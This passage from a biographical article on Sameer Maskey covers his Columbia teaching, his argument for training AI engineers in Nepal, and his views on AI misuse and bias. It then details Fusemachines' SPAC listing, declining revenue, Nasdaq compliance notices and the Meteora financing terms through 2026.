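Maskey continued to teach at Columbia while running the company. His early course covered statistical methods for language processing, and his later ones were closer to business. TechLekh mentions one on data science and technology entrepreneurship, shared between the business school and the computer science department. By 2018 he was teaching Deep Learning, AI for Business and Programming for Entrepreneurs, according to Sijapati.

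He is an adjunct, so he teaches part-time and is not on the permanent faculty. According to the prospectus, he has been an adjunct associate professor since 2019, which fits with Columbia University calling him an assistant professor in 2017. The prospectus is less reliable on his earlier career, since it puts his time at IBM before his doctorate.

He probably still holds the post, since both the prospectus and the company's website describe him in 2026 as currently teaching. Neither lists a course or a term, so it isn't certain that he taught a class this year.

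The fellowship's documented link with Columbia is the MicroMasters, which other members of the engineering faculty taught. When Fusemachines opened a training centre in Kathmandu in June 2019, it credited the curriculum to "Columbia University faculty and AI industry experts". Maskey had written the training programme for his first Nepali employees himself. He may well have drawn on his own Columbia courses, but there is no record of which ones.

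### The case for democratizing AI

Maskey wrote in Fusemachines' December 2025 letter from the chief executive that "talent is everywhere, but opportunity is not". His first example is his own life. He grew up without a computer at home, and he told Rana that without his scholarship to Bates he would be living "a very different life". He said in the AIwire interview that many children in Nepal were better than him and "just didn't get lucky".

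The first fellowship was a rough test of this idea, because people in Kathmandu took the same online courses that Columbia offered everyone else. Maskey says they did as well as his students in New York and that nearly all finished. Columbia reported that none had dropped out by the halfway point, although those with jobs were struggling to keep up.

He also argues that large technology companies can outbid everyone else for AI engineers, so smaller firms and older industries go without. Training people in places where those companies don't recruit would, in his view, increase the supply and bring income to poorer communities, and the new engineers could work on local problems that outsiders overlook. The Finnish newspaper Kansan Uutiset describes one such project, an application students built to warn poultry farmers of disease before an outbreak kills their birds. Maskey applies the same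 reasoning to rural America.

The results support the claim that Nepal has people who can do advanced AI work. They show less about how common such people are, because Fusemachines accepted only about one applicant in fifteen in 2017 and a much smaller share later, and it chose people who already knew mathematics and programming. When Rana asked whether Nepali students were prepared for such a course, Maskey replied, "Most are not ready to take the first class." He added that Nepal had done what it could with limited resources. The college courses address this lack of preparation better than the fellowship does, but the company has published even less about their results.

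### Who benefits from the training

The fellowship is also a way for Fusemachines to recruit, as Maskey has openly said. He called it "a sort of sourcing place for us" in 2018, and a year later he said he wanted a pool of talent both for his company and for Nepal. By his figures, it is a cheap way to recruit. If the company hired half of a cohort of 25, the training would cost it between $3,200 and $4,000 per engineer hired. Columbia University reported that the company then paid market rates or better in Kathmandu, but that these were a third of the rates in New York or Silicon Valley.

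The same article put the company's retention rate for engineers at 100%. That was less impressive than it sounds, because the first fellowship was only half over and many of the engineers must have been recent hires. The article also promoted Columbia's online programme, so the university had an interest in the story.

Pay that is low by American standards can still be good in Nepal, and a job in Kathmandu gives an engineer a reason to stay. AIwire reported that fellows sign nothing legally binding, so they can take the free training and then join a competitor. Nobody has published how much fellows earn, how many still work in AI or how many have emigrated. There also seems to be no independent evaluation of the programme, even though British aid money helped to pay for it.

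Sumana Shrestha, who worked at Fusemachines, told Kansan Uutiset that cheap labour was a curse for Nepal's IT industry because foreign companies preferred to use it for routine tasks. Maskey wants to address this problem by moving Nepal into more skilled work. He told ICT Frame in 2021 that if Nepal became known for AI talent, more foreign companies would buy services there, and Nepalis could also build products for their own industries. But he said in the same interview that Nepali industry was not yet using AI. Until then, Nepal had benefited mostly through jobs and skills.

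### Misuse, bias and jobs

Maskey's idea of responsible AI starts with access. In the December 2025 letter, he wrote that the company wanted AI to be "accessible, equitable, and safe", and promised more tools for managing security, bias and risk. He also planned an advisory board, partly to hold the company to its values. He didn't explain in the letter how the tools would work or what powers the board would have.

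He had been more specific in earlier interviews, where he worried mainly about people misusing the technology. He told B360 in 2018 that someone could already program a drone to kill everyone of a particular skin colour, and that the drone would not hesitate. To Rana he described AI as potentially "the best tool for suppression and surveillance", citing mainly facial recognition. In the same conversation he proposed putting facial recognition on drones delivering medicine so that they could find the right patient. The two positions are compatible if patients agree and someone controls what happens to the images, but he didn't discuss such conditions. In 2021 he did say that personal data belongs to the person, that companies should set ethical rules for using it and that governments should pass privacy laws.

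He dismissed machines turning on humanity as very far off, because he thought they would first have to be conscious and fighting for their own survival. This reply is weak because the usual argument for that danger requires only a capable system pursuing a goal its makers didn't intend. Some of his other remarks from the time have dated. In 2019 he told Rana that no machine could read a philosophy book and discuss it with you, but chatbots now do this routinely.

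His views on bias seem to have become more cautious. In 2018 he told Sijapati that AI would minimise human bias in hiring and help recruiters choose the "right" candidate. But a program that learns from past hiring decisions may also learn the prejudices behind them. By 2025 he was listing bias among the things the company needed tools to control. Bias matters for Fusemachines in particular because the company now sells a program that interviews job applicants and evaluates their answers.

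His predictions about jobs have changed as well. He told B360 that automation was already eliminating jobs and would eliminate more, including in call centres. "This is just reality!" he said. Three years later, he told ICT Frame he thought AI would take another 10 to 20 years to replace employment. Until then it would mostly help people do more, so that a loan officer might process 30 applications instead of 20. He didn't say what would happen to loan officers' jobs if the number of applications stayed the same.

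## Taking Fusemachines public and running it in 2026

Fusemachines reached the Nasdaq by merging with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a listed shell with no business of its own. A SPAC sells shares to the public, usually at $10 each, puts the money in a trust account and then has a limited time to find a private company to merge with. When it finds one, each public shareholder can keep their shares and own part of the merged company, or redeem them for a portion of the trust. The private company takes over the SPAC's stock exchange listing, but receives only the money left in the trust after redemptions.

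### The merger with CSLM

The SPAC was CSLM Acquisition Corp., whose backers came from Consilium, an investment firm that specialises in emerging and frontier markets. Fusemachines (2024) announced the agreement, with a stated value of $200 million, on 23 January 2024 and expected to close it by the end of June. Maskey called the listing "a historical one for any company of Nepalese origin".

The merger took almost 16 months longer than planned. The two sides amended their agreement in August 2024, and the US securities regulator did not clear the registration papers until 30 June 2025. The deal closed on 22 October 2025, and trading under the symbol FUSE began the next day, as Fusemachines (2025) announced.

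Fusemachines reported the closing on Form 8-K, which listed American companies use to disclose important events. The $200 million was in new shares valued at $10 each, not cash. Fusemachines' shareholders received about 19.2 million of them in exchange for their old shares, and the company set aside another 0.8 million for holders of options and warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. The merged company had 28.35 million shares in all, worth about $284 million at the same price.

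Legally, Fusemachines became a subsidiary of the former shell, which then took its name. The accounts treat Fusemachines as the buyer.

### The cash raised and Maskey's stake

The company received only about $9.4 million after costs, mainly because most of CSLM's public shareholders had taken their money back. At closing, 901,955 public shares were left. Holders had redeemed roughly 95% of an estimated 19 million public shares. This estimate is based on the 4,743,750 shares held by CSLM's insiders, since a SPAC's founders usually hold one share for every four sold to the public.

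Private investors also bought 1,184,000 shares at the closing. In 2024 CSLM's affiliates had committed to invest up to $19.44 million, but part of that was to cover Fusemachines' running costs before the merger. The $9.4 million therefore better measures what the company had to spend on growth.

Maskey held 5,772,780 shares, or 20% of the merged company, most of them in his own name and the rest through trusts and family. Two funds run by Consilium together owned about 30%. Maskey's shares were worth about $58 million at the merger price, and the same number would have been worth about $2.5 million a year later.

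Maskey may now hold a slightly different number of shares. MarketBeat's *Fusemachines (FUSE) 10K Form and Latest SEC Filings 2026* (2026) lists a change in his holding that he reported on 8 January 2026. Five other directors and officers reported changes the same day, so the changes look more like share awards than sales.

Maskey's new employment contract set a base salary of $495,000, equal to about 6% of the company's 2025 revenue. He can earn a bonus of up to another $495,000 if he meets his targets, and would receive a year's salary if the company dismissed him without cause.

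### The "breakout year"

Two months after the listing, Maskey wrote in his December 2025 letter that "2026 will be a breakout year for us". He planned to concentrate on retail and real estate and to spend more on sales. He meant to sell AI Studio, a platform for building AI applications, and AI Engines, programs for particular jobs such as detecting fraud in travel retail.

Fusemachines' revenue fell from $8.81 million in 2024 to $7.71 million in 2025 and did not recover in the first half of 2026. It was $1.88 million in the first quarter, according to MarketBeat (2026), and about $1.8 million in the second, 12% less than a year earlier. At that pace, revenue for the full year would be about $7.4 million.

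Maskey chose more flattering measures in his April 2026 letter. He wrote that Fusemachines had ended 2025 with no debt and had improved its adjusted EBITDA by 25% by cutting costs. Adjusted EBITDA is profit or loss before interest, tax, depreciation and other items that the company chooses to leave out, so it can improve while revenue falls if the company spends less. He called 2025 "challenging but defining" and did not mention that revenue had fallen.

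The company's operating losses were still large. Ratios published by the market-data site Fundamentei (2026) imply an operating loss of between $9 million and $10 million a year, more than the company's revenue. Stock Analysis lists a net loss of only $694,000 over four quarters. The gap probably comes from accounting gains that bring in no cash. When a company's share price falls, its liability for some of the warrants and similar contracts it has issued shrinks, and accounting rules can count the reduction as income.

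According to secondary reports, the company had $368,000 in cash on 30 June 2026. The reports also mention a going-concern doubt, a formal statement in the accounts that a company may lack the money to keep operating for a year. Fusemachines had already listed its ability to continue as a going concern among its risks when the merger closed.

### Partners, acquisitions and advisers

Maskey made the most progress on partnerships. In December he had promised a network of partners and resellers, and by April he had named five: Amazon Web Services, Modulaire, TalentConnect, Global Teams and Genese. Amazon Web Services was providing credits, money and help with closing sales. Maskey did not say how much revenue any of the five had brought in.

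In a later agreement, Qintess, a Brazilian company, committed to buying at least $6.5 million of products and services over three years, according to Fusemachines' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* of 12 August 2026. Those sales are still to come, but spread evenly they would be about $2.2 million a year, more than a quarter of Fusemachines' 2025 revenue. In return, Qintess can receive up to 1.25 million Fusemachines shares. The first 750,000 were due within ten business days, before Qintess had to reach any spending target. It gets another 250,000 after two years if it has bought $4.5 million worth, and the last 250,000 after three years if it has bought the full amount.

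Maskey's acquisition plans went less well. In December he said the company would be "fairly aggressive" in buying other businesses, mostly profitable ones. In April he was still evaluating candidates, and there is no sign that the company bought one. By the summer it had little cash to offer, and its falling share price made paying in shares expensive.

He had also promised two advisory boards, one of AI experts and academics and one of people working in the industries the company serves. He mentions neither in his April letter. Fusemachines did add Hirschberg, who supervised Maskey's doctorate at Columbia, to its board of directors on 31 May, according to its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* of 1 June 2026. She is a member of the US National Academy of Engineering and led Columbia's computer science department from 2012 to 2018, so she has the kind of expertise he wanted from an advisory board.

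Hirschberg also became chair of the compensation committee, which normally handles executives' pay. Fusemachines reported no arrangement behind her selection and no business dealings with her that required disclosure. Still, as Maskey's former supervisor, she is less detached in judging his pay as chief executive than a stranger would be.

### The turn to AI agents

In December, AI agents were last on Maskey's list of goals for 2026, but by April they were his main subject. An AI agent carries out tasks with several steps, while a simpler system only answers questions. Maskey wrote that automating complex work had become possible in the previous six months, and that he was rebuilding AI Studio around agents.

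His main example was the Interview Agent, which evaluates job applicants and helps coordinate hiring. Fusemachines was already using it in its own first-round technical interviews. In October 2026 the company added consent controls for candidates. Consent matters, but it doesn't show that the agent's assessments are accurate or fair.

Maskey argued in the April letter that many AI projects never get past a trial because businesses tolerate so few mistakes. If an agent handling refunds was wrong even 1% of the time, he wrote, a company might not offer it to all its customers. He said Fusemachines' agents achieve the "last mile of high accuracy" because each is built for a narrow purpose. The argument is reasonable, but he gave no error rates for the Interview Agent or any other product.

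Maskey has at least partly kept his promise to move into agents, since the Interview Agent is in use. It is unclear whether customers will pay enough for them, and revenue for the first half of the year is not very encouraging.

### Notices from Nasdaq

Nasdaq first warned Fusemachines a month after the listing, writing on 24 November because the company had missed the deadline for its third-quarter report (Fusemachines, 2025). The company filed the report four days later.

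The warnings in 2026 were about the company's value. To stay on the Nasdaq Global Market under the standard that applies to it, Fusemachines needs listed securities worth at least $50 million and publicly held shares worth at least $15 million. Publicly held shares exclude those owned by directors, officers and anyone with more than 10%, who together owned well over half of Fusemachines at the merger.

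On 27 March 2026, Nasdaq notified Fusemachines that its total value had been below $50 million for 30 business days in a row. The company had until 23 September to get back above that level for ten consecutive business days, according to its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* of 2 April 2026.

The company had also fallen short of the $15 million requirement. On 7 July Nasdaq confirmed that the company was compliant again and closed the matter, according to Fusemachines' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* of 8 July 2026. On 24 July Nasdaq sent a new notice under the same requirement, with a deadline of 20 January 2027.

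Fusemachines' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* of 24 July 2026 gives the period of the new shortfall as 10 June to 23 July. If so, the company's public shares were already worth less than $15 million again when Nasdaq closed the earlier case, which makes the July recovery look even weaker.

The share price kept falling after that. The first row below uses the agreed merger price. The other rows draw on FinancialContent's *Fusemachines Inc* (2026), Stock Analysis and Fundamentei. Missing figures were calculated from a total of about 29 million shares.

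| Date | Share price | Value of the whole company |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2025 | $10.00 | $284 million |
| 4 August 2026 | $1.24 | $36 million |
| Late August 2026 | about $0.70 | $20.2 million |
| 30 October 2026 | about $0.43 | $12.5 million |

Fusemachines almost certainly missed the September deadline, since its value in late August was less than half of what it needed. It was still listed on Nasdaq on 30 October, according to Fundamentei. A company that misses a deadline isn't delisted at once, because it can appeal or apply to move to a lower tier. Fusemachines has raised the possibility of moving to the Nasdaq Capital Market, which has lighter requirements. But Nasdaq also expects shares to trade at $1 or more, and Fusemachines' shares had dropped below that by late August.

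### Meteora's "up to" $10.66 million

On 4 August 2026, Fusemachines (2026) announced an investment of "up to $10.66 million" at $4.20 a share from Meteora Capital, which had already backed the merger. The market price that day was $1.24, so Meteora appeared from the headline to be paying more than three times the market price.

The terms in Fusemachines' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* of 4 August 2026 are much less generous. Meteora paid $2.05 million in cash for a note that requires Fusemachines to repay $2.5 million on 12 February 2027. The note carries no stated interest, but the extra $450,000 is equivalent to an annual rate of about 45%. Meteora can instead convert the debt into about 595,000 shares at $4.20 each.

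The remaining $8.61 million is what Meteora would pay if it used all of its new warrants, which let it buy 2.05 million shares at $4.20 each. It has no obligation to use them, and would have little reason to while the same shares sold on the market for $1.24, let alone for less than 50 cents. About four-fifths of the advertised investment therefore depends on the share price more than tripling from its level on the day of the announcement.

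The fixed $4.20 price does protect the other shareholders, because Meteora can't claim more shares as the market price falls. But Fusemachines also had to amend an older agreement with Meteora as a condition of the deal.

That agreement dates from July 2025 and is a prepaid forward. In a typical prepaid forward, a SPAC pays an investor in advance for shares that the investor agrees not to redeem, and the investor repays some of the money if it later sells them. The reference price in Meteora's contract, which governs any shares or warrants Fusemachines issues under it, was originally $12. In February 2026 the two sides agreed to lower it each week in line with the market, according to Fusemachines' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* of 4 February 2026. The minimum was $5 for half of those securities and $2.50 for the other half. By August the market price was below both minimums.

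The $2.05 million was useful to a company with so little cash, but it would cover less than three months of losses at the rate Fundamentei's figures imply. Repayment is due three weeks after Nasdaq's January deadline.

### His posts in December 2026

Maskey is still chief executive of Fusemachines and has sat on its board since January 2013. He also has his part-time post at Columbia.

Maskey became Fusemachines' principal financial officer and principal accounting officer when Christine Chambers left on 31 August 2026, a year after she had joined as finance chief. He took on the roles until the company could find a successor, which made him responsible for both running the business and reporting its results. Fusemachines' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* of 7 August 2026 confirms both changes. The company said that Chambers was leaving for new opportunities and had no disagreement with it.

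He may have since given up that role. On 8 September, David R. Wells filed his first statement of ownership in Fusemachines, according to MarketBeat. A new finance chief would have to file one, but so would a new director or large shareholder.
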